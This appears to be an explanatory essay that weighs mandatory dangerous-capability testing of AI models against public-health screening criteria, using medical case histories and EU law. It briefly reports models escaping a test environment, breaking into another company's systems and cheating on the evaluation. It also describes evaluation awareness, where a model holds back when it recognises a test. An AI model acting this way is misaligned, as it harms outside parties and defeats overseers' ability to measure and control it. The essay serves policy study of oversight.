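# When mandatory dangerous-capability screening of AI models is justified by public health criteria

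## What screening criteria ask, and what an AI capability test is

Screening means testing every member of a defined group, with no prior sign of a problem, to find the few that need action. Health services screen newborn babies for rare metabolic disorders, and adults for cancers of the breast, bowel and cervix. Most people screened are healthy, and the test may take up their time, worry them and sometimes lead to an unnecessary operation. Public health bodies have therefore developed written criteria for deciding when screening is worthwhile. The best known are ten principles that the World Health Organization published in 1968.

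Developers of artificial intelligence now run tests with a similar purpose. Before releasing a new model, a developer may check it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A capability is dangerous if it could materially help cause severe harm, even if no one ever uses it. Some of this testing is voluntary, and some is required by law. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have been required since August 2025 to evaluate them for systemic risks (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, 2026).

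Testing AI models can do harm, so a rule that compels a test of every model in a class needs justification. Medical specialists have debated the same problem for decades. Sturdy, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner*, quote three of them: "All screening programmes do harm. Some do good as well". Medical screening does harm through false alarms, missed cases and treating people who would never have fallen ill. With AI, a false alarm can hold back a useful model, and a false all-clear can make a dangerous one seem officially approved.

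### The ten principles and why Wilson wrote them

In the spring of 1962, Max Wilson, a medical officer at the British Ministry of Health, toured 15 American cities and Vancouver to study mass screening, and met 97 people who ran it or knew about it. *Max Wilson and the Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Hall, 2020) recounts that he found American agencies had been screening the public for nearly fifteen years, but nobody could say in any detail what good it had done. People moved away before anyone could follow them up. Public clinics found the cases but private doctors treated them, so the clinics never received the results. The people who came for testing were also not representative of the population.

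The World Health Organization later asked Wilson and a Swedish clinical chemist, Gunnar Jungner, for a short briefing paper, which grew into a book. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, proposed ten principles. In plain words:

1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
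4. The condition has a recognisable latent or early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand the natural history of the condition, meaning how it develops from latent to declared disease.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, is in balance with spending on medical care as a whole.
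10. Case-finding continues over time and is not a single campaign.

*Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) describes an earlier list of ten criteria, which an American conference drew up in 1951. Eight of them resemble principles in the 1968 book. Only four requirements appear in every version Schielen compared: a treatment, the facilities to deliver it, a suitable test, and a public willing to take the test.

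Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat a condition was perhaps the most important criterion. If early treatment does not improve the outlook, early diagnosis only gives people longer to worry. They gave the example of lung cancer. In at least one survey, patients whose cancer was found on a routine chest X-ray lived little if any longer than patients who went to a doctor with symptoms. Rarity did not rule a condition out. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless a baby goes on a special diet, affects one to five births in 10,000, according to *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* (Cornel, Rigter and colleagues, 2020), but it still justified screening because the consequences of missing it are so serious. This precedent is relevant to AI because a model with a catastrophic capability might also be rare.

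Wilson and Jungner also wanted trials of early treatment done before the treatment became routine. Once doctors routinely treat early disease, a trial that withholds treatment from half the patients starts to look unethical, so nobody runs it. Belief in the treatment then passes, in their phrase, into "the realm of folklore".

Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 versions of the list containing 367 principles. They reduced these to 12 and consulted a panel of international experts (18 in the first round, 12 in the second). Eight of the 12 match something in the 1968 list. The additions mostly concern the running of a programme. One is that high-quality evidence should show that the programme's overall benefits outweigh its harms, including overdiagnosis, which is a correct positive result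 for something that would never have caused trouble. Another is that the whole programme, and not only the test, should be ethically acceptable and should protect participants' rights and informed choice. A third is quality management, with stated goals, monitoring, and dedicated funding for both.

The official British criteria, which Briggs and Slade (2019) present alongside the consensus list in *Evaluating the Integration of Genomics into Cancer Screening Programmes*, are stricter than that list in places. They include evidence from randomised trials that the programme reduces illness or death, and they give cost-effective prevention priority over screening.

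The emphasis on programmes matters most where the test is weak. AI has no single agreed test, and neither does mouth cancer, the subject of *Evolving Principles for Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma Screening Programs*. Even a mouth cancer test that performs well does little for the population unless people are also invited, tracked and promptly referred.

### Screening, confirmation and suspicion

Wilson and Jungner adopted a 1951 American definition of screening as sorting apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. Anyone who screens positive then has a slower, more accurate test to confirm or rule out the disease. Briggs and Slade describe the usual pairing, in which a mammogram or stool test flags nearly all the cases along with many healthy people, and a biopsy or colonoscopy then identifies which of them have the disease.

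Screening differs from testing on suspicion. A doctor who orders a scan for a patient with chest pain is responding to a complaint. In screening, as Cornel and colleagues point out, nobody asked for the test, so whoever offers it has to justify it, and whoever compels it has a greater burden of justification. A regulator that orders tests of one AI model after an incident is testing on suspicion, whereas a law that makes developers test every model above a certain size imposes screening. Wilson and Jungner called this selective screening, since it covers only a high-risk group.

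They also distinguished case-finding from surveys. A survey measures how common a condition is and how it develops, whereas case-finding brings people to treatment. They argued that mixing the two causes confusion, because case-finding needs a settled rule about who counts as ill, and surveys are done to work out what that rule should be. Much published testing of AI models looks more like a survey in this sense, because it measures what models can do without an agreed consequence for any particular score.

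### Counting right and wrong results

Investigators judge a screening test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available measure of the truth. Wilson and Jungner gave an example with 100 people, 20 of whom are anaemic. The test measures haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and flags anyone whose level is at or below a chosen cutoff. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

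| | Cut-off at 12 g per 100 ml | Cut-off at 10 g per 100 ml |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemic and flagged (true positives) | 19 | 15 |
| Anaemic but cleared (false negatives) | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives) | 70 | 78 |
| Sensitivity | 19 of 20 = 95% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| Specificity | 70 of 80 = 88% | 78 of 80 = 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 19 of 29 = 66% | 15 of 17 = 88% |

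Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Moving the cut-off raises one and lowers the other. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is the figure that matters to someone who has just tested positive. It falls as the base rate falls. The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the condition (here 20%). The same definitions apply to AI models, with "above the capability threshold" in place of "anaemic". A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra precautions.

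Wilson and Jungner were willing to accept a fairly high rate of false positives in a screening test but wanted very few false negatives. A missed case can be a disaster for the patient, and with an infectious disease such as tuberculosis it also lets the infection spread.

Applying these criteria requires knowing where illness begins, and often nobody does. Blood pressure and blood sugar vary across the population with no gap between the healthy and the sick, so borderline cases can far outnumber clear ones. In the 1960s, one common definition of diabetes would have applied to roughly 13% of adults in England and Wales, when no one knew whether treating mild cases helped. Wilson and Jungner advised treating only clear cases and running randomised trials on borderline ones until it was clear whether treatment helped.

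They also noted that when a cut-off on a trait defines a disease, there are no false positives, because everyone past the cut-off is ill by definition. Errors still occur in practice because most tests measure the trait indirectly. AI capability seems similar. No natural gap separates models that can help a novice grow a pathogen from models that cannot, so somebody has to draw the line, and the test is an indirect and noisy measure of which side a model falls on.

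### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as an assessment of whether a system is approaching or passing a threshold of ability that enables severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind and eleven other institutions, had already distinguished tests of what a model can do from "alignment evaluations", which test its inclination to cause harm.

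Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists what to specify, including the harmful outcome, the actor and their existing resources, the bottleneck the AI model removes, and the physical obstacles that remain, such as the need for centrifuges even when a model can fully explain uranium enrichment.

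Evaluators then choose a task to stand in for the harmful act. Testing whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a bioweapon would be unethical, so they may ask the model exam questions about synthesising a pathogen instead. The substitute task can measure the wrong skill. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), from the evaluation company Pattern Labs, gives the example of evaluators who fear that a model can discover new security flaws. They give it code with a flaw in it and test whether it can extract a hidden piece of information. This measures skill at exploiting flaws and may reveal little about the model's ability to discover new ones.

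The evaluators then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, a step known as elicitation. They vary the prompts, allow repeated attempts, and give the model tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, run commands and check its own work. These choices can change the results a great deal. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats it mathematically as an estimate of that bound.

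A test can be scored pass or fail, but a graded score, such as one that gives credit for each milestone on the way to a goal, is better because it shows a model getting closer to the threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the meaning of a clean result depends on the size of the test and the failure rate it is supposed to exclude. In a test of 520 independent prompts, a model that gives harmful help once in a hundred prompts would get through without a failure about 0.5% of the time, while a model that gives it once in a thousand would get through about 60% of the time.

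The next step is to compare the score with the capability threshold, usually with a margin. Developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they set a warning level below the capability level they fear. They measure the margin in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how much training has gone into a model. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, hold it back, or run a more demanding test.

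The tests come in a few main forms. Question sets are cheap and quick. Agent tasks give the model tools and a job that takes many steps. In a cyber range, the model attacks a mock computer network. Human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful or proxy task with the model than with other available tools. These trials take the most time and money.

Mougan and colleagues arrange three cybersecurity tests much as a doctor would arrange screening and follow-up tests. The first, HonestCyberEval, which they call a "screening evaluation", shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. This makes the task much easier than real hacking, so a model that fails probably poses little risk of this type, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If the result is concerning, a regulator could then use BountyBench, which is closer to the working conditions of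 security experts, or CyberGym, which covers more cases and appears to cost the most.

The reason for that sequence is that a negative result means more than a positive one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, attributes to Luca Righetti the argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), however, held that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Both can be right, because failure on an easy task is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, and nobody can fully check that they did.

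### The principles as questions about AI

Doctors already assess screening against the ten principles. In *Pulmonary nodules and CT screening*, Ruparel, Quaife and colleagues (2016) applied them to lung cancer scans. They judged that the principles on treatment and the test, and several others, were met, and left the one on facilities open. The table below lays the basis for a similar assessment of AI, by analogy. The nearest published parallel is by Mougan and colleagues, who start from European law. Under that law, a required evaluation must be suitable (informative enough about the risk), necessary (no lighter test does as well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). These conditions overlap with the principles on the test and the cost, but they help much less in deciding whether anyone can act usefully on a positive result.

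| Principle | Question about AI models |
|---|---|
| Important problem | Could the capability help cause severe harm, even if few models have it? |
| Accepted treatment | Do safeguards, restricted access or delay actually lower the risk from a flagged model? |
| Facilities | Are there enough evaluators, secure test sites and confirmatory tests to deal with every positive? |
| Latent stage | Is there a period when the capability exists but nobody can yet do harm with it? |
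| Suitable test | Does a quick test separate models above the threshold from models below it? |
| Acceptable test | Will developers and the public accept the access, secrecy and delay that testing involves? |
| Natural history | Does anyone know how the capability grows, and how often it leads to real harm? |
| Whom to treat | Is there a rule, made in advance, for models above, below and near the threshold? |
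| Cost | Would the same money and expert time prevent more harm elsewhere? |
| Continuity | Does testing recur when a developer retrains a model or gives it new tools? |
| Benefits against harms (2018) | Does the programme as a whole prevent more harm than it causes? |
| Ethics (2018) | Does it treat developers, users and the wider public fairly? |
| Programme quality (2018) | Does anyone track the errors and correct them? |

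For a model that its developer keeps on its own servers, the latent stage runs roughly from the point in training when the dangerous ability appears to the day outsiders can use it. Testing during this stage gives the developer lead time, which is the time gained by finding a problem earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. The developer can still add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw it after release. The release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot be undone, so testing is useful only before release.

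The interval is not always harmless, either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, models had broken out of their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

Natural history is the principle that AI is least able to meet, and medical writers disagree about whether screening can begin without meeting it. Briggs and Slade, writing about screening whole populations for cancer genes, concede that doctors do not know how often those genes cause cancer in ordinary people. They argue that a programme should go ahead anyway, because only testing the population will show this. Wilson and Jungner would have called such a programme a survey and kept treatment decisions out of it. An AI regulator could make the same separation by requiring tests and reports first, and attaching consequences to the scores once it knew what they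 meant.

As a corollary of the cost principle, Wilson and Jungner thought it might be better to treat everyone without testing where nearly everyone has a condition, as with intestinal worms in some regions. If almost every new frontier model were above some threshold, the equivalent would be to require the safeguards for all of them.

### Where the analogy strains

Medical screening involves large numbers of people, but there are few frontier models. Suppose only five models have been confirmed to be above a threshold, and a test flagged all five. Its observed sensitivity is 100%, but a test with a true sensitivity of only 55% would also flag all five about one time in twenty. Models also come from a handful of developers with similar methods, so a test that misses one dangerous model may well miss others for the same reason.

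The models being tested also change quickly, whereas a disease such as anaemia is much the same from one year to the next. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. A test that ranked one year's models may give all of the next year's models full marks, and so no longer distinguish between them. Repeating the test often helps less than it would in medicine. One of the American lists that Schielen reproduces noted that a missed case matters less when another test will follow soon, provided the disease is not "rapidly progressing".

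Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. If it recognizes the test, which is called evaluation awareness, and holds back, the result is a false negative that a larger sample will not correct. Scores can also overstate the skill being tested. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models that got into Hugging Face's systems obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation, which would inflate their scores.

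The danger a model poses also depends on who uses it. A novice, a trained biologist and a state laboratory start with different skills and equipment, so the same model poses a different risk with each. Haemoglobin level is a property of one patient, but a model can be classified as dangerous only relative to an assumed user, and assuming a different user would change the threshold.

The largest difference is who a wrong result harms. In cancer screening, it is mostly the person who takes the test. With AI, a false positive harms the developer and customers who wait for the product, while a false negative mainly harms strangers. Some other medical tests are closer to the AI case. Mass chest X-rays began chiefly as a way to stop tuberculosis spreading, and the health of the person being X-rayed was at first a secondary aim. Tests for army recruits and life insurance applicants are closer still,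 since their purpose is to certify the healthy, and the American list singled them out as cases where false negatives are very serious and false positives may not be. Protecting others is a reason to make a test mandatory, and that reason is missing when the only person at risk is the one who declines it. The difference in who is harmed also gives developers and the public reason to want the cut-off in different places.

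## What trials and compulsory programmes in medicine have shown

Several large screening programmes have succeeded or failed for reasons that the ten principles predict. But the most admired programme, which tests newborns for phenylketonuria, began with little of the evidence that the principles require.

### Phenylketonuria

The brain damage in phenylketonuria comes from a build-up of phenylalanine, a component of protein that affected babies cannot properly break down. *Showing Value in Newborn Screening* (Grosse, 2015) cites a finding that about 95% of untreated people with the disorder have below-normal intelligence, and about 80% a severe or profound disability. The treatment is a diet low in phenylalanine, which has to start in early infancy because it cannot undo damage already done. In 1960 the American microbiologist Robert Guthrie devised a blood test that worked a few days after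 birth. Public laboratories in New York at first refused to use it because they thought the disorder was too rare, according to *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening*.

Others were keener on the test. The US Children's Bureau tried it on more than 400,000 infants in 29 states, and an advertising campaign compared its price of 50 cents with the $100,000 cost of keeping a disabled person in an institution for life. Massachusetts made testing compulsory in 1963. By 1975, 43 states had such laws and 90% of American newborns were tested. These figures come from *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, published by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Programmes around the world now test 38 to 40 million babies a year for at least one disorder, according to *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025*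 (Webster, Gaviglio and colleagues, 2025).

The NHGRI history also describes how little anyone knew at the start. The American Medical Association opposed compulsion, as did many researchers in the field, though more quietly. Eight of nine consultants to California's health department wanted further evaluation before mass testing. In 1965 a committee of American paediatricians pointed out that doctors had diagnosed only a few children in the first month of life and had treated none of them for as long as six years. The first systematic check of the test's accuracy appeared in 1974, eleven years after the first law. It found that programmes were missing about 10% of affected infants, and that retesting confirmed the classical form of the disorder for only 5.1% of positive results, or about one in twenty.

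Doctors also disagreed about which babies with moderately raised phenylalanine needed the diet. The diet could cause malnutrition, and there were reports of deaths among infants on it. Nobody knows how many healthy babies were harmed. A later search for such cases, described in *Adverse Medical Outcomes of Early Newborn Screening Programs for Phenylketonuria*, found no population-based studies, only one author's report of two infants put on the diet after false positives.

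Screening for phenylketonuria continued despite these faults because the benefit to each affected child was so large. No randomised trial established that benefit. Much of the early evidence came from families in which an older child had become disabled before diagnosis, while a younger sibling who started the diet in infancy had not. The economic case was weaker. In California, it cost $2,500 to find each affected child and about $8,000 to provide the diet for ten years, compared with $162,000 for institutional care, a ratio of 15 to 1. In Mississippi, the ratio was 1.4 to 1. Grosse points out that such analyses compared screened children with untreated children, when they should have compared them with children diagnosed late and then treated.

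Even a weak comparison can show an effect as large as the difference between severe disability and a normal life. Most screening has much smaller benefits, and weak comparisons can be badly misleading about those.

### Neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve cells in young children, seemed an ideal candidate for screening. Most of these tumours release substances that can be measured in urine. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months of age. For children diagnosed between the ages of one and four, five-year survival is around 55%, according to *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* (Testing Treatments). Kyoto began screening infants in 1973, and survival among the city's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2%, according to *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016). Japan extended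 the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s.

Some North American doctors wanted to start screening babies for neuroblastoma at once, but others secured a controlled study in Quebec, reported in *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma* (Woods, Tuchman and colleagues, 1996). German researchers followed with a larger study that tested children at a later age, in case the earlier programmes had tested babies too soon. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) gave the first results, and *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) gave the final ones. Both studies compared regions that offered the test with regions that did not, without randomisation.

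| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at testing | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Children eligible | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Took the test | 91%, then 74% | 61% |
| Cases of neuroblastoma | 118, against 54.5 expected | 13.4 per 100,000 births, against 9.3 in the control area |
| Advanced disease | 22 cases after age one, against 14.4 expected | 3.7 per 100,000 screened children, against 3.8 in the control area |
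| Deaths from neuroblastoma per 100,000 | 4.8, against 3.3 to 5.3 in control areas | 3.5, against 3.8 in the control area |

In both places screening found many more tumours, but advanced disease and deaths did not fall. The excess of advanced cases in Quebec was small enough to be due to chance.

The test correctly cleared about 99.9% of healthy children, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*. Because the disease is so rare, only 52% of positive results in Quebec and 8.4% in Germany were correct. The test did find real tumours, 43 in Quebec and 149 in Germany, but most were not the ones that screening needed to find. In Quebec, 52 children developed the disease after a normal result, and stored samples showed that 49 of them had levels too low to detect at six months or earlier. In Germany, 14 of the 55 children whom the test had wrongly cleared died,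 compared with 3 of the 149 whose tumours it had found.

Woods attributes this to a biological difference between the tumours. Most of the tumours that screening found would have disappeared on their own or responded to mild treatment. The dangerous ones released too little of the marker to be detected, grew too fast for a test at a fixed age to catch them, or resisted treatment even when small.

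Overdiagnosis was therefore substantial. Schilling and colleagues estimated that it affected 7 children per 100,000 screened. Screening detected about 10 per 100,000, so roughly two-thirds of the children diagnosed gained nothing from it. Complications of treatment caused all three deaths among the 149 German children, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*.

Some evidence favours screening for neuroblastoma. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* reports a death rate by age eight of about 19 per million among screened children and 33 per million among the rest. But parents who accept a test may differ from parents who skip it in ways that affect their children's survival. The Japanese government halted the national programme in 2003, partly because of the risk of overdiagnosis, according to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* (Katanoda,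 Hayashi and colleagues, 2009). The change in deaths after the halt is a better check on whether screening saved lives. The National Cancer Institute reports that deaths stayed about the same, while infant diagnoses dropped sharply.

Woods cites an estimate that, between 1989 and 2002, doing the study first spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment, spared another 5,000 a false alarm, and saved $574 million.

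### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Survival is the share of diagnosed patients still alive a set time after diagnosis. Screening changes who gets a diagnosis and when, so it can raise that share without preventing any deaths. This is why Kyoto's survival figures could improve so much.

Lead-time bias arises because survival is measured from diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer even if the patient dies at the same age. For example, a child diagnosed with cancer at age two who dies of it at six counts as a death within five years. If screening had found the cancer at six months and the child had still died at six, the child would have counted as a five-year survivor.

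Length bias arises because tumours grow at different speeds. A yearly test will happen at least once while a tumour is detectable but silent for two years, but has only about a one in twelve chance of catching a tumour that goes from detectable to obvious in a month. Screening therefore finds a disproportionate share of slow-growing tumours, and patients with these tend to do better even without screening.

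Overdiagnosis can raise the survival rate without preventing any deaths, because it adds cases that would never have caused harm. Suppose 100 children have neuroblastoma and 50 die, so survival is 50%. If screening then finds another 100 children whose tumours would have vanished on their own, the same 50 deaths are now among 200 children, and survival is 75%.

Researchers can avoid all of these problems by counting deaths among everyone offered the test, including people who declined it and people whose disease it missed, and comparing the count with that of a similar population not offered the test.

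### A blood test for many cancers

Deaths take years to accumulate, so investigators often measure something that happens sooner. The largest recent example is NHS-Galleri, a trial in England of a blood test that looks for traces of many cancers at once, reported in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The trial staff took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and invited them back for two more annual samples. A laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. At first, neither the participants nor the trial staff knew whose samples were being tested.

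The trial aimed to reduce diagnoses at stage III or IV, when a cancer has usually spread, for twelve types that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The planners had expected a drop of about 20%. The trial failed on this measure. After three rounds, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the other had such a diagnosis, a ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

The trial's secondary results look better. Diagnoses at stage IV, the most advanced, were 14% lower in the tested group, though the confidence interval extended to no difference. Stage III diagnoses rose from 287 to 360, and some of these cancers may otherwise have been found at stage IV. Emergency diagnoses fell by 21%. These results are exploratory, because the trial's statistical plan ruled out formal tests of secondary results once the main one had failed. The trial's website, NHS-Galleri, nevertheless announced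 the results under a headline about fewer diagnoses of the most advanced cancers. GRAIL, which makes the test, paid for the trial and was responsible for the analysis.

Screening of all kinds caught 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the other, although finding more cancers was not the trial's goal. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report a specificity of 99.55%, and 52% of people with a positive result had cancer. Sensitivity was weaker, as the test flagged only 31% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a blood sample. Cancer was diagnosed in 237 more people in the tested group than in the other. Sasieni and colleagues cannot yet tell how many of those diagnoses were early finds and how many were overdiagnosis. They will analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits, but they did not design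 the trial to be large enough for that analysis to be conclusive. The results so far do not justify using the test in routine screening, though later results could.

People with a positive result joined the same queue for scans and biopsies as patients with symptoms. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the American research institute RAND, compared the eight English regions that hosted the trial with the thirteen that did not. It measured the share of patients with suspected head and neck, lung or upper gastrointestinal cancer who waited more than 28 days for an answer. In the first six months, that share rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the trial regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the difference between these changes was 3.4 percentage points.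 It was 4.8 points in the next six months and no longer statistically significant after that.

Ranji, in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, attributes the delays to more people with a possible cancer sharing the same scanners and specialists. That is plausible but probably incomplete. In the first six months, referrals for these cancers rose by about 24 per 100,000 people in the trial regions, relative to the others. The first round of testing produced only 722 positive results, for cancers of every kind. That could explain the rise in a population of about three million, but the trial regions, eight of England's 21, hold several times as many people. Publicity about the trial may have sent other people to their doctors. The regions were not assigned at random, so they may also have differed in other ways. The effect was modest and temporary, and Mann and colleagues doubt that it changed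 the trial's main findings. Without their analysis it would have gone unnoticed, because a screening trial normally follows only the people who enrol in it.

### Illinois's premarital HIV test

All of these trials relied on volunteers, but from January 1988 to September 1989 Illinois required couples to take an HIV test before they could marry. The Los Angeles Times' *Couples Rush to Wed, Avoid Test for AIDS* reported that officials expected to find 80 to 400 infected people a year among 200,000 applicants. In the first six months, 70,846 people took the test and eight were positive, according to a summary prepared for the Connecticut General Assembly. The testing cost about $2.5 million, or $312,000 per case found, while the state health department's own counselling and testing programme was finding cases for $2,000 each.

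Reason's *Testing AIDS Policy* reported similar later totals, with 23 positives among 160,000 applicants, and state officials suspected half of the positives were false. The law applied to a group that was easy to test but had little of the disease. Reason quoted a policy specialist who said the people at highest risk, drug users and gay men, were unlikely to be applying for marriage licences.

Some couples also avoided the required HIV test by marrying in another state. Marriages in Illinois fell by about 14% while the law was in force and rose markedly in neighbouring states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wedding Rites in Illinois Dip; Study Cites Required AIDS Test*. The clerk of Kenosha County, just across the Wisconsin border, issued 41 licences to Illinois couples in the first seven months of 1987 and 888 in the same months of 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leave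 State to Avoid Required Step for Marriage License* (1988). Louisiana repealed a similar law after six months, having found a handful of cases among about 15,000 people.

Rarity alone does not explain the failure. About one applicant in 8,900 tested positive in those first six months. Phenylketonuria, which did justify compulsory screening, was rarer, found in about one in 14,000 newborns tested in Massachusetts.

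The programmes differed in what a positive result led to. A baby with phenylketonuria went on a diet that prevented brain damage. In 1988 doctors had little to offer someone with HIV and no symptoms. The result might have led a couple to protect the uninfected partner, but the law required nothing of them and let them marry regardless. Screening was also the cheapest way to find most of the affected babies, because nothing distinguished them at birth, while Illinois already had a far cheaper way to find people with HIV. The $2,000 figure is therefore stronger evidence against the Illinois law than the $312,000 one. As Grosse observes, the value of finding a case cannot be judged from the cost of finding it alone.

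### When a worthwhile test may be compelled

The ethicist James Childress and nine co-authors (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, set out five conditions that a public health measure should meet before it overrides people's liberty, privacy or other moral claims:

1. Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: the probable benefit outweighs the claims it overrides.
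3. Necessity: no less intrusive policy would achieve the same goal. Paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment comes before locking them up, and anyone who prefers force has to show why.
4. Least infringement: if some coercion is necessary, officials use the mildest form that works and disclose no more private information than they must.
5. Public justification: officials explain their reasons openly to the people affected.

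The Illinois law did best on the fourth criterion, because couples did not have to show their results to the county clerk and doctors reported positive results to health officials without naming patients. The law failed on effectiveness, and the counselling programme made it hard to call the law necessary. On proportionality, a law review article, *Mandatory Premarital HIV Testing*, argued that such statutes would eventually intrude on hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, and barely slow the spread of the virus.

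The first two conditions largely overlap with the screening principles. Necessity goes further, because a test can do more good than harm and still not be worth compelling if voluntary testing would achieve most of the good. Only the benefit that compulsion adds should count in its favour. In Quebec, parents volunteered 91% of newborns for the neuroblastoma test at three weeks. American screening finds fewer than 400 babies with phenylketonuria a year, so if voluntary testing reached the same share of them, testing every remaining baby by law would find at most 36 more. Those extra cases may justify compulsion, because the children face permanent brain damage and have no say in the matter. The justification would be weak if the benefit were small or if adults were deciding for themselves.

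The early American laws probably achieved more than that, chiefly by changing what hospitals did. In 1964 virtually every baby in Massachusetts maternity hospitals had the test, while in 32 other states fewer than half of the hospitals had set up a programme, so many parents had no offer to accept. Price also matters. At a Malaysian hospital where parents had to pay for a wider set of newborn tests, only 36% of babies had them, according to Khoo, Thong and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Perspective, Ethical Considerations, and a Position Statement*. Requiring hospitals to offer a free test is therefore a middle course between doing nothing and forcing families to accept, and the necessity criterion requires trying it before compulsion. Khoo and colleagues would reserve compulsion for programmes with minimal risks and significant benefits that no alternative can match.

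### What to check in another field

Medical experience suggests that the first thing to look for in any compulsory testing programme, including one for AI models, is a count of harm. The number of models a test flags, like the number of tumours found in Quebec, could double without anyone being safer. Lead time helps only if a developer does something useful with it. Measuring harm will be harder than in medicine. Quebec could be compared with Ontario, where babies were not tested, but a hosted AI model serves users in many countries, so people in a country without a testing law may be using models screened under another country's law. Comparisons between developers, or before and after a change in the rules, would be more practical but would give weaker evidence.

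It also matters which models a test misses. Quebec's investigators could explain their missed cases because they had kept the samples. The equivalent for AI would be to keep each cleared model and its test records, and to retest it when a better method appeared or an incident cast doubt on the result. Without that, a programme could keep catching the mild cases and missing the dangerous ones. Length bias is a particular worry because tests at fixed points are better at catching an ability that builds up over several versions than one that appears suddenly between tests.

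Mann and colleagues measured waiting times for patients outside the trial, and a regulator could similarly record how long other urgent evaluations wait while specialists deal with flagged models. It could also compare the cost of each useful finding under mandatory screening with the cost under testing on suspicion, and track whether developers move to avoid the test, as couples in Illinois did.

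## Which laws and proposals make testing compulsory

A committee reviewing a proposed screening programme would ask who is tested, who does the testing, what the test looks for, when it happens, and what follows a positive result. Few AI laws settle all of these points. The European Union requires developers to test their most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish how they test and to follow what they publish. A developer can meet this requirement with poor tests, as long as it describes them honestly.

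### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The compute limit, like an age limit in cancer screening, is easy to check but only a rough guide to risk.

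The limit may soon cover far more models than intended. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the limit within a few years, which would probably lower the base rate of dangerous models among those screened. They asked the Commission to update the limit or give developers a quick way to contest it.

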